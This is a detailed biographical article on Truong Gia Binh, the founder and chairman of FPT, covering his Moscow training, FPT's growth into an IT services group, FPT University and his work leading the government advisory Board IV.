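# Truong Gia Binh: scientist, founder of FPT and Vietnamese business leader

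## From Moscow mathematics to a trading company, 1956 to 1990

Truong Gia Binh (Trương Gia Bình, born 1956) is a Vietnamese businessman and former scientist who chairs FPT, a Hanoi group in technology, telecommunications and education. He and twelve colleagues founded the company in 1988, and by July 2026 it employed more than 88,000 people. Truong is his family name, but Vietnamese people normally go by their given names, so he is called Binh below.

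Binh grew up and trained in an economy that the state ran almost entirely. In North Vietnam, and after 1976 in the reunified country, ministries set output and prices under a central plan, farmers belonged to cooperatives, and foreign trade passed through state companies. By the mid-1980s the system was failing, with chronic shortages and runaway prices. In December 1986 the Communist Party adopted Doi Moi ("renovation"), market reforms that freed most prices, made room for private business and opened the country to foreign investment. The reforms took years, and the National Assembly passed a general law on private companies only in December 1990, more than two years after Binh and his colleagues had started their company.

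The government in Hanoi selected strong school-leavers for scholarships to universities in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It expected them to come home and work in its ministries, universities and research institutes. Binh's early career followed this route closely until he was about thirty.

### Hanoi and Moscow

Sources disagree about where Binh was born. Giả Hủ (2026), in *Từ nhà khoa học đến Chủ tịch FPT* ("From scientist to chairman of FPT"), gives his birth date as 19 May 1956 and his birthplace as Quang Nam, a province on the central coast. *The Vietnam's Digital Leap*, in which FPT's subsidiary FPT Software summarises a Bloomberg programme about him, gives Da Nang. These two accounts hardly conflict, because Da Nang is the city next to Quang Nam and governments have repeatedly merged and separated the two. *Xuất thân nghề giáo, cặp bài trùng Chủ tịch Trương Gia Bình*, an article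 reposted on a Vietnamese website, gives Nghe An, several hundred kilometres to the north, and adds that Binh lived in Hanoi from the age of two.

In 1956 the line between North and South Vietnam ran between Nghe An and Quang Nam, and free movement across it had ended the year before. A child born in Quang Nam that May would have had to cross a closed border to be living in Hanoi by 1958. Vietnamese biographies often give the family's ancestral home instead of a birthplace, so the sources may conflict because Binh was born in Nghe An to a family from Quang Nam. This is a guess, and the source for Nghe An is the weaker one.

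Binh attended the specialist mathematics class at Chu Van An, one of Hanoi's oldest secondary schools. According to Thu Phương (2026), in *Phát hiện 2 cựu học sinh chuyên Toán Chu Văn An*, he and his friend Bui Quang Ngoc lived on the same Hanoi street, went to school together from second grade and shared the back desk in that class. Ngoc joined him in founding FPT and much later became its chief executive.

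He went from Chu Van An to the Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics at Lomonosov Moscow State University. In the Russian tradition, mechanics is a branch of applied mathematics. Researchers write equations for how a beam bends, a fluid flows or heat spreads through a solid, then solve them or work out how the solutions must behave. The university taught physics in a different faculty. The reposted article lists an earlier degree from Hanoi University, but he would not have had time for one. A Soviet first degree took about five years, so to graduate in 1979 he would have started by about 1974, the year he turned 18.

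Most accounts put his graduation in 1979 and his doctorate, from the same faculty, in 1982. Giả Hủ gives both dates, as does Nikkei Global Management Forum's *Truong Gia Binh*, a profile for a business conference held in 2015. Some accounts give 1978 for the first degree, but without evidence. World Economic Forum's *Truong Gia Binh* gives 1983 for the doctorate, in a garbled sentence that omits the name of the degree. In the Soviet Union a state commission issued the diploma some time after the candidate had defended the thesis, so a defence late in 1982 could have led to a diploma dated 1983. Without the diploma itself, 1979 and 1982 are the better-supported dates.

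The doctorate was almost certainly a *kandidat nauk*, or candidate of sciences, the lower of the two Soviet research degrees. After a first degree, a student normally spent three years passing examinations and writing a thesis, then defended it in public before a council of specialists. The higher degree, doctor of sciences, usually came much later in a career and would have been extraordinary for a man of 26. Western universities generally treat the candidate degree as equivalent to a PhD. Vietnam called it *phó tiến sĩ*, roughly "vice-doctor", until the late 1990s, when the government upgraded its holders to *tiến sĩ*, "doctor". The Vietnamese press now uses that title for Binh.

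Binh is better described as a mathematician than as a physicist, and "specialist in mechanics" is probably better still. The World Economic Forum lists his degree as "Maths-Physics", which matches the Soviet classification of degrees by broad branch of science but is no evidence that he worked as a physicist. The branch called "physical and mathematical sciences" covered pure mathematics, mechanics, physics and astronomy. Moscow State University still translates the candidate degree in this branch as a PhD in physics and mathematics, for example in a 2019 notice congratulating a Chinese graduate student on his defence.

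Neither the Nikkei forum nor the World Economic Forum gives the title, subject or supervisor of his dissertation, and a search in Russian and Vietnamese found none of them. The research group he later set up in Hanoi was named for heat and mass transfer, which suggests a possible subject, but the name is weak evidence because it was chosen four years after the defence.

In 1991, when Binh had been running a company for three years, the Vietnamese state made him an associate professor (*phó giáo sư*). In Vietnam this is a personal title, one rank below professor, that holders keep whatever job they do. The World Economic Forum overstates his rank when it says he has been "a Professor since 1991".

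### The Heat and Mass Transfer Group

Back in Vietnam, Binh took a post at the Institute of Mechanics in Hanoi, part of the Vietnam Institute of Science, the state's main network of research institutes. The date of his return is not entirely clear. In the reposted article he says he returned in 1985, which leaves three years after his doctorate unaccounted for.

When he returned to Vietnam, a scientist's salary was not enough to feed a family. FPT Software describes triple-digit inflation in this period, and state salaries could not keep up. Binh has recalled a friend complaining that he was too hungry to support a wife and children, and saying that they had to do something. Binh added that he had long thought about escaping poverty, so he set up a group at the institute and "began doing business".

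Binh founded the Heat and Mass Transfer Group in June 1986. Heat transfer is the study of how heat moves through and between materials. Mass transfer is the study of how substances move, such as water leaving a grain of rice as it dries. The two usually go together because drying, cooling and boiling all involve both, and the mathematics is much the same. People trained in mechanics can sell their help in this field to factories.

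Giả Hủ says the group had the modest aim of earning enough for its members to go on doing science. According to the Nikkei forum's profile, Binh had dreamed since defending his thesis of building a company that would help lift his country out of poverty. Both may be true, but the modest version deserves more weight. It fits Binh's own anecdote about the hungry friend, which shows that scientists had reason to seek extra income. Also, the Party had not yet adopted Doi Moi in June 1986, so a scientist in a state institute had little reason to plan for a large company of his own.

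### A contract in search of a company

The sideline changed in 1988, when Binh and his colleagues had the chance to supply computers to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which ran most of the Soviet Union's leading research institutes. Binh's years of study in Moscow presumably helped him deal with such a customer. But a research group could not carry out the contract. The computers had to enter Vietnam, or at least pass through Vietnamese hands, before going to the Soviet Union, and the rules of the time allowed only organisations with import and export rights to handle this. According to Giả Hủ, this is why Binh decided to gather scientists into an enterprise licensed for commerce, foreign trade and technology transfer.

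The deal was a barter worth about US$1 million, in which the Vietnamese side delivered computers and the Academy gave equipment in return. Barter was common within the socialist bloc because roubles and dong were of little use abroad and dollars were scarce, but it meant the seller had to resell the equipment to get money. The dollar shortage and Western controls on selling advanced electronics to the Soviet Union probably help explain why Soviet scientists bought computers through Hanoi. The contract also brought the new company into contact with Olivetti, the Italian computer maker.

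FPT's *20 years of achievements* (2009) contains a tribute from Do Cao Bao, then a deputy general director, who lists trading with Eastern Europe among the decisions Binh shaped. The company published it when Binh was about to hand over the post of general director, so a critical assessment was unlikely. Still, the tribute agrees with the other accounts that FPT began as a trader and that the trade was Binh's idea.

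### Thirteen founders and a food company

The Food Processing Technology Company was founded on 13 September 1988, with 13 members and Binh as director. Giả Hủ writes that it had practically no capital, property or cash. A million-dollar contract was enormous for such a company. According to Thu Phương's headline, the two former desk-mates, both 32, loaded the computers themselves.

The Nikkei forum calls all 13 founders scientists, while FPT's anniversary history describes them as young people who hoped to prosper from the country's reform. Ngoc is the best documented of them after Binh. Like Binh, he studied abroad, taking a mathematics degree in 1979 at Kishinev, now Chisinau in Moldova, and a doctorate on databases in 1986 at Grenoble in France. He taught at Hanoi's Polytechnic University, where he headed the informatics department. According to *Xuất thân nghề giáo, cặp bài trùng Chủ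 tịch Trương Gia Bình*, he had taught for nine years when he gave up the post in 1988 at Binh's invitation. That total is possible only if it starts in 1979 and includes his time on the French doctorate. His database expertise was a considerable asset to FPT, which had no money, and his first job there was to run its informatics centre.

According to FPT Software, the founders called themselves a food company because officials had suggested food processing. Binh had approached what FPT Software calls the Ministry of Technology, wanting to start a high-tech business but with no clear product in mind. The suggestion made some sense, since food was scarce in Vietnam in 1988 and drying or chilling it is a textbook problem in heat and mass transfer. The founders then moved quickly to computing, which they taught themselves from books imported from Hong Kong.

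This story is hard to reconcile with the one about the Soviet contract. Giả Hủ says the computer deal came first and the company existed to carry it out, whereas in FPT Software's account the founders started the company to process food and later turned to computers. That account has an airline ticket booking system as the first project and does not mention the Soviet Academy. The two versions can be partly reconciled if the booking system was the first software project and the barter the first large sale. Giả Hủ's order of events is more convincing, though, because it explains, as a plan to process food would not, why the founders needed a company in 1988 and why that company needed trading rights. FPT Software was also condensing a television portrait made 37 years after the event. If Giả Hủ is right, food processing was more a label that officials would accept than a business that the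 founders tried and abandoned.

They needed official acceptance because the company belonged to the state. Binh and his colleagues could not have registered a private company of this kind in 1988, because the law on such companies was still two years off. FPT remained a state enterprise until its equitisation in 2002, when it became a company with shares, some of them in private hands. A public body therefore had to sponsor the new firm and answer for it. The National Institute of Technology Research did so, and its head, Vu Dinh Cu, signed the founding decision on 13 September 1988. The business had no assets and presumably owed a good deal to the institute that gave it legal status.

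The company kept "food processing" in its name for two years. According to the stockbroker BSC, it took a new name on 27 October 1990. The Vietnamese name translates roughly as the Company for Technology Development and Investment. The English name, the Corporation for Financing and Promoting Technology, preserved the initials FPT. By then the company was moving into selling computers and assembling computer systems for customers in Vietnam, and it no longer did any food processing.

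In the reposted article, the company instead turned to technology in 1995 and changed its name in 2002. The 2002 change added "joint-stock" to the Vietnamese name when the company was equitised. The 1995 date is hard to believe because the company had started with a shipment of computers.

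## How FPT became an IT services group, 1990 to 2025

When FPT took its new name in October 1990, its main business was buying and selling computers, and software was a sideline. *History*, FPT's own timeline, dates the booking system for Vietnam Airlines to late 1990 and calls it the first commercial software contract. This further supports the view that the Soviet barter came first.

Until the United States lifted its trade embargo on Vietnam in February 1994, FPT had to buy American computers through third parties. It then approached IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard directly and, by its own account, became IBM's first partner in Vietnam. FPT expanded from distribution into systems integration, which means combining computers, networks and software into a system a customer can use. According to a 2018 feature in VnExpress, it did this work for the tax and customs authorities and for banks.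 VnExpress is an online newspaper that FPT launched in 2001, so it is not an entirely independent source.

In 1996 FPT ran a computer network called Trí tuệ Việt Nam ("Vietnamese Intelligence"), which had more than 10,000 members but no connection abroad. When Vietnam joined the internet the next year, the government licensed FPT as one of the first four service providers. FPT overstates its role when it takes credit for breaking a monopoly, because the state telecommunications company still controlled the country's connection abroad.

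Binh ran the company throughout these years. The first large decision that his colleagues credit to him personally came in 1998.

### The million dollars of 1998

After the Asian financial crisis began in Thailand in July 1997, FPT turned to foreign markets. Do Cao Bao, who then ran FPT's highest-earning unit and later sat on its board, has given two reasons. A company that sold only in Vietnam would fail if the Vietnamese economy did, however good its managers were, and the home market was too small. FPT's 16 software developers brought in about US$400,000 in domestic sales. Binh had been watching India, where firms such as Infosys and Wipro employed tens of thousands of people to write software for foreign clients.

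At FPT's first strategy conference, in September 1998, he proposed that the company do the same. FPT calls the meeting Dien Hong, after an assembly in 1284 at which elders urged the emperor to fight the Mongols.

Both main accounts of the meeting credit Binh with the idea, but they differ on how the others reacted. In the 2018 feature, Binh recalled that everyone else opposed it and thought he was joking. He asked for US$500,000 and got US$1 million. VnExpress' *The journey of Vietnamese tech companies going global* (2025) gives Bao's version, in which Binh wrote US$500,000 on the board, Bao proposed doubling it and the entire room agreed. Both accounts end with double Binh's original figure, so the resistance was probably weaker than he remembers.

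The US$1 million was two and a half times FPT's annual software sales at home, and VnExpress describes it as all the cash the company had saved in ten years. The slogan was "export or die". According to VnExpress, the meeting resolved to shut down if the money ran out without result, but Bao has also described a milder rule, under which the managers would reconsider the venture. The milder rule is easier to believe, because FPT carried on after the money ran out. VnExpress also says the money was meant to train 100,000 programmers at US$5,000 each. That cannot be right, because it would have cost US$500 million, and the fund would have covered only 200 programmers.

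FPT founded FPT Software on 13 January 1999 to export software through outsourcing, in which a client abroad specifies a program and engineers in a cheaper country write, test or maintain it, usually for a fee based on the days they work. Few people expected a Vietnamese company to manage this. Do Cao Bao (2025) recalls in *Startup nation, startup Vietnam* that even the World Bank did not believe it. Nguyen Van Khoa, now FPT's chief executive, also described "immense skepticism and a lack of policy support" to Manh Chung (2025) in *FPT's successful global journey*.

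### Bangalore and Silicon Valley

Binh went to Bangalore, the centre of India's software industry, to learn how the industry worked. He questioned officials, executives and engineers. Nguyen Thanh Nam, a colleague who later became chief executive, searched rubbish bins for papers that Indian programmers had thrown away. FPT also brought an Indian training course, Aptech, to Vietnam, which had only about 2,000 programmers in the 1990s.

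FPT began its American venture in June 1999, releasing 1,000 balloons over Hanoi to send off its team, and closed its US office in the spring of 2002. Binh has blamed himself for much of the failure. FPT had recruited students of English and taught them to program because it thought American customers wanted fluent salespeople, an idea he later called "silly". It had also sent out a Vietnamese manager, told only to find customers, which Binh compared to leaving someone in a jungle with a knife and asking for an airport. The company then hired an American sales director, but too late to help. The dot-com crash of 2000 also contributed to the failure by wiping out many possible clients. By Bao's account, the contracts FPT won in these years were worth a few thousand dollars each.

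FPT's Bangalore branch did no better than its American office. Hoang Nam Tien, who headed FPT Software for eight years, told VietNamNet that FPT employed 30 Indians there and could not find them any work. Tien said FPT failed in America before trying India. Binh put India first in a January 2025 speech reported by Trong Dat, and so does Bao. Binh may have made his study trip to Bangalore before the American office opened, and FPT may have set up its branch there afterwards, which would explain the conflicting accounts.

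Tien also puts the early losses at "millions of dollars", more than the 1998 meeting had approved. If he is right, Binh kept the venture going after its losses had gone well past the agreed limit.

Binh next sought very large customers, whose names would reassure smaller ones. He started with IBM and Hewlett-Packard. FPT already sold their equipment in Vietnam, which gave him bargaining power that his software company lacked, and he offered them a deal: "You buy one from me and I will buy 1,000 from you." IBM took him to France, where he faced 20 of its executives alone and won software work for IBM France.

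### Why Japan worked

FPT turned to Japan in 2000. In Binh's account, money was running out and the staff were losing heart when Ishida, a contact at the Sumitomo group, introduced FPT to leading Japanese corporations. At first, customers told Binh they would gladly buy once they had learned English, which he came to understand as a polite refusal.

FPT's engineers learned Japanese instead. They also had to learn Japanese working habits, since customers judged how FPT developed a program as well as the program itself. To show that its methods were sound, the company obtained certification in ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, in 2000. In 2004 it was certified at the top level of CMM, an American scale for how reliably an organisation develops software. Its first successful deal in Japan was with Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, and a partnership with Hitachi followed in 2003.

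Binh attributes the success to language. He says FPT discovered that no other country had IT engineers who were willing to learn the local language. That goes too far, because Chinese firms were already selling programming to Japan, and many of their engineers spoke Japanese. Bao explains more precisely that American and European clients always compared FPT with Indian firms, which had more engineers, more experience, better-known names and better English. The Indian firms' English was no advantage in Japan, where companies did business in Japanese. Low prices also helped Vietnamese firms, which began with the simpler work of coding and testing.

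FPT Software also attributes its success in Japan to loyalty. After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, Binh flew in with supplies, and 199 of FPT's 200 staff in Japan chose to stay, which may well have won the company friends. The Japanese business had already taken off by then, although Pham Minh Tuan, an FPT Software executive, says it took off afterwards. FPT (2010) gives its Japanese subsidiary's revenue as US$5.1 million in 2005 and US$25.8 million in 2008.

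Other accounts put revenue from Japan at US$5.4 million in 2005, the year FPT opened that subsidiary, and at US$62 million in 2014. These figures fit FPT Software's description of a nearly twelvefold rise over the subsidiary's first decade. Revenue from Japan exceeded US$500 million in 2024, according to Viet Nam News' *FPT earns $500 million in revenue from Japan market*. Growth therefore averaged about 31% a year up to 2014 and about 23% a year after that. FPT Software claims growth of at least 30% every year, which cannot be right for the later period, even allowing for the fall of the yen against the dollar.

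Japan supplied about 60% of FPT's software exports in 2017, but only 38% of FPT Software's revenue in 2023, according to VietNamNet. Japan's share fell because other markets grew faster. With well-known Japanese customers as references, FPT went back to America and Europe, and this time also bought companies there. In 2014 it acquired the Slovak IT subsidiary of RWE, a German energy group, along with contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. In 2018 it bought 90% of Intellinet, a consulting firm in Atlanta. Consultants help a client decide what to build, which pays better than coding to someone else's design. Binh had high hopes for the deal and waited up in Hanoi for news of the signing. He said afterwards that Vietnamese companies could now "acquire American firms on American land".

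### Shareholders, a listing and the end of retail

While FPT was looking for customers abroad, it was converted from a state enterprise into a shareholding company, following a decision by the prime minister dated 28 February 2002. In this process, called equitisation, officials value an enterprise and sell some of its shares to employees and other investors. Binh had been the director of a state body, and the state could in principle have replaced him. From March 2002 he was chairman, chief executive and a shareholder of the new company.

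In October 2006 the American private equity firm TPG and Intel Capital, the chipmaker's investment arm, invested US$36.5 million in FPT. On 13 December FPT's shares began trading on the Ho Chi Minh City Stock Exchange, making it the first Vietnamese IT company to list. In January 2007 Binh's own 5.1 million shares were worth about US$164 million, more than four times what the two investors had put in. He still held about 7% of the company in 2023, far too little to control it by votes alone.

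For years FPT looked more like a retailer than a software company. It reported revenue of US$1 billion in 2008, mostly from trade, and around 2011 mobile phones brought in 70% of its sales. Its managers had to persuade the stock exchange that FPT was not a retailer, which became harder when they founded FPT Retail in 2012 and opened shops in every province.

FPT reversed course in 2017, with Binh as chairman and Bui Quang Ngoc as chief executive. It sold 30% of FPT Retail to funds associated with the investment firms VinaCapital and Dragon Capital, and 47% of its distribution arm, FPT Trading, to the Taiwanese distributor Synnex. FPT kept minority stakes in both businesses. Under accounting rules it now reports its share of their profits but not their sales, so its reported revenue fell. Its 2018 revenue was VND23,214 billion (about US$1 billion), roughly the same in dollars as ten years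 earlier, but far more of it came from services.

### Replacing the founder

Binh stepped down as chief executive in 2009, after 21 years, and stayed on as chairman. Nguyen Thanh Nam, who had searched the bins in Bangalore, succeeded him and served for two years. Truong Dinh Anh, who had built up the internet business, took over in 2011 and resigned in September 2012. Binh then did both jobs until 31 July 2013, when the board appointed Ngoc, his old desk-mate. Ngoc served until March 2019 and handed over to Nguyen Van Khoa, who still holds the post.

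There is little evidence that FPT could not manage without Binh in 2012. Nam and Anh ran the company in difficult years, when Vietnamese inflation passed 20% and the group depended heavily on selling phones. They also had less freedom than their title suggests, because each answered to a board whose chairman had run the company for two decades and knew its staff well.

Ngoc worked under the same arrangement, and it lasted. He was Binh's age, had been at FPT from the start and had no need to prove himself to the other founders. His appointment delayed the generational change by almost six years, which was probably its main use. Khoa has now been chief executive for longer than anyone except Binh. FPT has therefore managed, on its second attempt, to replace its founder as a manager, though it has never tried to replace him as chairman.

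### The size of the company by 2025

FPT's annual revenue from IT services abroad first passed US$1 billion in 2023, although FPT and VnExpress both date this to 2022. Bao explained the discrepancy in an interview with The Investor, *$1 bln in software exports and FPT's desire to conquer 'unlimited market'*. FPT Software signed contracts worth US$1 billion in 2022, but its revenue that year was US$800 million.

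The company had meant to get there by 2020. It missed its target for Japan by more, aiming for US$600 million by 2020 (FPT 2015) and passing US$500 million only in 2024. Bao says FPT would rather aim for 50 and reach 30 than aim for 10 and be applauded. Its targets are therefore poor forecasts, including the latest one for Japan, which is US$1 billion by 2027.

The group's results since it gave up retail are as follows, in billions of dong.

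| Year | Revenue | Pre-tax profit | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23,214 | 3,852 | 16.6% |
| 2019 | 27,717 | 4,665 | 16.8% |
| 2020 | 29,830 | 5,260 | 17.6% |
| 2021 | 35,657 | 6,335 | 17.8% |
| 2022 | 44,010 | 7,661 | 17.4% |
| 2023 | 52,618 | 9,203 | 17.5% |
| 2024 | 62,849 | 11,071 | 17.6% |
| 2025 | 70,113 | 13,039 | 18.6% |

Revenue tripled in seven years, growing by an average of about 17% a year, and profit grew by about 19% a year. Revenue growth slowed to 11.6% in 2025, after exceeding 19% in each of the previous four years. Growth in overseas IT services also slowed, from 27.4% in 2024 to 14.3% in 2025.

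IT services are a smaller part of FPT than its reputation suggests. FPT's *Annual Report 2024* puts revenue from IT services abroad at VND30,953 billion, about half the group's total. FPT reported in a press release that its whole technology business, at home and abroad, earned 47.2% of that year's pre-tax profit. The rest came mainly from telecommunications and education.

FPT is still Vietnam's largest IT services group by revenue. It was the largest IT services company on *Fortune*'s 2024 list of South-East Asia's 500 biggest companies by revenue, according to FPT Software. That ranking overstates the size of its IT services business a little because it counts the whole group's revenue, including broadband and schools. But the technology business alone took in VND39,110 billion in 2024, about US$1.5 billion. *Becoming World-Class* (2025), a teaching case from Nanyang Technological University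 in Singapore, also calls FPT the country's largest IT services provider.

Anh Khôi (2026), in *FPT lập kỷ lục ngành CNTT Việt Nam* ("FPT sets a record for Vietnam's IT industry"), reports that FPT paid the state VND11,291 billion in tax in 2025, the most of any private technology company for the third year running. Because the ranking covers only private companies, it excludes Viettel, the army's telecommunications group, which has far larger revenue than FPT.

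## FPT University, Board IV and other public roles, 1998 to 2026

In 1998, the year he persuaded FPT to sell software abroad, Binh became chairman of the Vietnam Young Entrepreneurs Association. Many of its members ran small private firms, while Binh directed FPT, which was still a state enterprise. The difference mattered less in practice because FPT had to support itself from its own earnings. Private business grew quickly during his term, which lasted until 2005, helped by an Enterprise Law that took effect in 2000 and made it much easier to register a company.

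In 2002 Binh helped found VINASA, the software industry's association, and became its chairman. VINASA puts the industry's requests to the government, arranges trade missions and gives annual awards for Vietnamese software. He was still its president in October 2017, according to VTV's *Gov't sets up Private Economic Development Research Board* (2017). By March 2026 he was signing official letters as chairman of VINASA's founding council, and Nguyen Van Khoa, FPT's chief executive, chaired the association itself. Profiles that still call Binh VINASA's chairman are out of date.

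He was also dean of the Hanoi School of Business, which Vietnam National University opened in 1995. He had learned management by running FPT. It is unclear when he stepped down as dean. In July 2012 the prime minister appointed him to the National Council for Sustainable Development and Competitiveness, and in 2013 he was a vice-president of ASOCIO, a federation of computing industry associations in Asia and Oceania.

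### FPT University

An outsourcing company can grow only as fast as it can hire engineers. By the mid-2000s FPT needed many more graduates who could program, work in a team on client projects and speak English or Japanese. State universities taught computing but produced too few graduates with all these skills. FPT's Aptech courses taught programming but didn't lead to a university degree.

FPT therefore founded its own university. In Vietnam a new university needs the prime minister's approval, which came in Decision 208/2006 of 8 September 2006. Binh became chairman of the managing board, which oversees the university on the owner's behalf.

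FPT owns the university and supplies its capital. Most of the university's income comes from tuition fees, which count as FPT's revenue. The Ministry of Education and Training regulates its admissions and programmes, and its degrees have the same legal standing as those of a state university. Students also spend a term working in a company, often FPT itself, so the university can supply FPT with recruits. A fall in demand for programmers would hurt both FPT's software business and the university's enrolments, a risk that a state university does not carry.

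Vietnam had private universities, in the ordinary sense of the word, before FPT University, though some accounts call it the country's first. Thang Long University opened in Hanoi in 1988 as a non-state institution, several more followed in the 1990s, and the Australian university RMIT began teaching in Ho Chi Minh City in 2001. The claim is a little stronger in law, because the government classed the older Vietnamese institutions as "people-founded" (*dân lập*) and issued rules for "private" (*tư thục*) universities only in 2005. FPT University was probably among the first under the new rules.

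FPT University, founded in 2006, seems to have been Vietnam's first university founded by a company with private shareholders. Calling it "the first university founded by a company" is too broad, because the state telecommunications company had run a degree-granting institute, the Posts and Telecommunications Institute of Technology, since 1997.

The university now has campuses in Hanoi, Da Nang, Ho Chi Minh City, Can Tho and Quy Nhon. FPT said in May 2025 that it had about 150,000 learners across its whole education business, including its schools and vocational colleges. Education brought in VND7,009 billion (about US$270 million) in 2025, a tenth of the group's revenue. FPT now does much more than train its own future staff, and because it also teaches schoolchildren, it has to be judged partly as a seller of education to families.

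In 2025 FPT introduced "Engineer 57" courses, named after Resolution 57, which the Communist Party's Politburo adopted in December 2024 to promote science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. UNDP's *Unlocking Private Sector Potential* says the resolution introduces incentives for companies to invest in research and development. A Party resolution sets a direction, and the National Assembly and the ministries must then write the laws and rules to carry it out. Much of Binh's work as a government adviser has concerned this second stage.

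### How Board IV came about

Board IV, formally the Private Economic Development Research Board, grew out of the Vietnam Private Sector Forum, where companies put their complaints to the prime minister in person. Binh chaired the forum's advisory board in 2017. Before that year's main session, the forum planned to survey chief executives' confidence. According to VietNamNet (2017), the forum's partner for the survey was the Young Entrepreneurs Association, which Binh had once led, and the Asian Development Bank gave technical help.

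Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc met the companies on 31 July, and the decision to set up Board IV followed. VTV calls the meeting the Vietnam Business Forum, probably by mistake, since that is a separate event dominated by foreign investors. The timing also suited the Party, whose Central Committee had adopted a resolution in June calling the private sector an important driving force of the economy.

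VTV reported the board's creation and Binh's appointment as its head on 6 October. The board held its first public event on 30 October, according to VietnamPlus' *National Private Economic Development Research Board debuts*.

Legally, the board is a working group within the Advisory Council for Administrative Procedure Reform, which the government created in February 2013. Phuc, then a deputy prime minister, signed the founding decision, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Thành lập Hội đồng tư vấn cải cách thủ tục hành chính* (2013). It made the minister of justice chairman and listed 26 members, including senior officials, foreign chambers of commerce and the associations of bankers, textile makers, shoemakers and seafood exporters. The software industry had no seat in 2013, but by October 2017 Binh was one of the council's deputy chairmen.

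The decision allows the council's chairman to set up working boards with part-time members. Board IV was presumably the fourth. The council may propose reforms to the prime minister and assess how well ministries carry them out. Neither the council nor Board IV can change a rule or make a ministry reply, so Board IV's influence depends on whether the prime minister takes up its proposals.

Binh's deputy was Don Lam, head of VinaCapital, whose funds bought into FPT Retail in the same year. Other members came from the Tourism Advisory Board, a shrimp producers' association and the business federation of Binh Duong, an industrial province near Ho Chi Minh City. They included the federation's chairman, Mai Huu Tin (FPT, 2017). Small businesses could reach the board through such associations, but most of its known leaders ran large companies.

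### From complaints to proposals

The board asks business associations what is obstructing their members, and sometimes surveys companies directly. It sorts the answers by subject and sends the prime minister a report with proposals. The Government Office, which serves the prime minister, can then pass the report to the ministries concerned.

In its report for the first quarter of 2023, the board drew on 30 business associations. One of their two main complaints was about delayed refunds of value-added tax. Exporters pay this tax on their materials but charge none on goods sold abroad, so the state owes them a refund. A Vietnamese news article, *Ban IV* (2023), says companies were waiting for trillions of dong with no payment date, and that wood processors were struggling in particular. The board warned that many firms would go bankrupt if the delays continued. That May, Prime Minister Pham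 Minh Chinh ordered faster refunds. The board can claim some credit, although exporters' associations had also been lobbying separately.

Board IV also sent Chinh a survey of 9,556 companies that spring. The Investor's *81% of surveyed firms pessimistic about Vietnam economic outlook* reports that 81.4% were negative about the economy's prospects for the year and only 4.2% were positive. The most common problem was a shortage of orders (59.2%), followed by access to capital (51.1%) and administrative and legal procedures (45.3%). Companies also cited the risk that officials would treat business activity as a crime (31.1%).

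Firms in trouble may have been more likely to answer, so the survey probably makes business conditions look worse than they were. Vietnam's economy still grew by about 5% in 2023. The figure on criminal risk is perhaps the most useful, because the survey let thousands of companies anonymously raise a subject that an individual company would hesitate to bring up with a minister. According to The Hanoi Times' *Businesses call for greater transparency in State governance*, the survey led to a call for more open government and quicker decisions between agencies.

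Visa policy is a clearer example of a rule change. The Tourism Advisory Board, which had a place on Board IV from the start, campaigned for longer stays for foreign visitors. In June 2023 the National Assembly extended electronic visas from 30 to 90 days, and visa-free stays for citizens of selected countries from 15 to 45 days. Hotels, airlines and tourism officials also wanted longer stays, so nobody can say how much the board contributed.

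The board's proposals on artificial intelligence were more closely related to Binh's own business. In March 2026 he signed Ban IV's *Tổng hợp khó khăn, vướng mắc liên quan đến các chính sách* (2026), a letter to Chinh that summarised companies' difficulties with technology policy. Vietnam had recently passed an AI law, and ministries were drafting the detailed rules. Companies complained that the draft requirement to label content made or edited by AI and the draft list of high-risk systems were too broad for the actual risk. They feared the rules would raise costs, especially for smaller firms, and slow investment.

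Board IV proposed that ministries review the drafts, rely more on checks after a product is in use, and give companies a fixed period to test new technology before strict inspections begin. It did not ask for the rules to be dropped. It made a similar case for drones. Manufacturers lacked test sites, national technical standards and a system for certifying pilots, and importing parts involved too many intermediaries. The board suggested a sandbox, in which companies try out a product under supervision before the ordinary rules apply.

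FPT builds and sells AI systems, so it stood to gain from lighter regulation. The letter presents the requests as those of associations and companies. Binh signed it as head of the board and chairman of VINASA's founding council, without mentioning his post at FPT. The Government Office added its electronic signature on 2 April, and a local authority in Ninh Binh province put the letter on its website. The complaints therefore reached officials other than the prime minister, but this does not show that any ministry changed its draft.

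### Resolution 68 and the board since 2025

On 4 May 2025 the Politburo adopted Resolution 68 on developing the private sector. It went further than the 2017 resolution by calling private business the most important driving force of the economy. The National Assembly soon passed Resolution 198 to put parts of it into effect.

The official figures are misleading about how much the private sector had grown since Board IV began. In 2017 VTV reported that private business accounted for 43.22% of GDP and 11.9% of jobs. Resolution 68, as translated in Vietnam Hội nhập's *Politburo adopts Resolution to bolster development of private economy*, gives about 50% of GDP and 82% of the workforce. Private employment cannot have risen sevenfold in eight years. The earlier job figure presumably counted only registered companies, while the later one includes more than five million household businesses. The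 GDP figures are easier to compare and show a modest rise.

Board IV's documented role in Resolution 68 begins after the resolution was adopted, and it is unclear whether the board also helped draft it. On 31 May 2025 Chinh told ministries to answer companies' requests within two weeks, as DTiNews' *Businesses’ requests must be responded in two weeks* reports. In August he ordered Board IV to report monthly on the state of business. The March 2026 letter covers both February and March, so the board did not strictly follow that schedule.

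Chinh also gave Binh a more ambitious task than collecting complaints. A government notice of 22 August 2025 assigned Binh, Don Lam and other board members to design a private economic development fund, according to Vietstock's *Việt Nam mulls private economic development fund, new business environment index* (2025). It is not clear whether the fund went ahead.

The Vietnam Private Economic Panorama was launched the following month to give companies of all sizes a place to share expertise and work with state agencies. VOV World lists Binh, Don Lam and Mai Huu Tin, who had all been on Board IV in 2017, as members of the Panorama's executive council. The council also included the heads of other large groups, such as Nguyen Thi Phuong Thao of Sovico.

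The March 2026 letter gives a mixed account of Resolution 68's first year. Companies said they were more confident and that officials listened more. But many of the promised policies still lacked detailed rules, and small firms found the existing ones hard to use. To claim tax relief for research, for example, a company had to consult several laws, with no guidance on how the science and tax rules fitted together. Household businesses were struggling to follow changes in tax and accounting. Board IV asked the prime minister to have the Finance Ministry, other ministries and local governments review the results with business representatives, one sector or region at a time.

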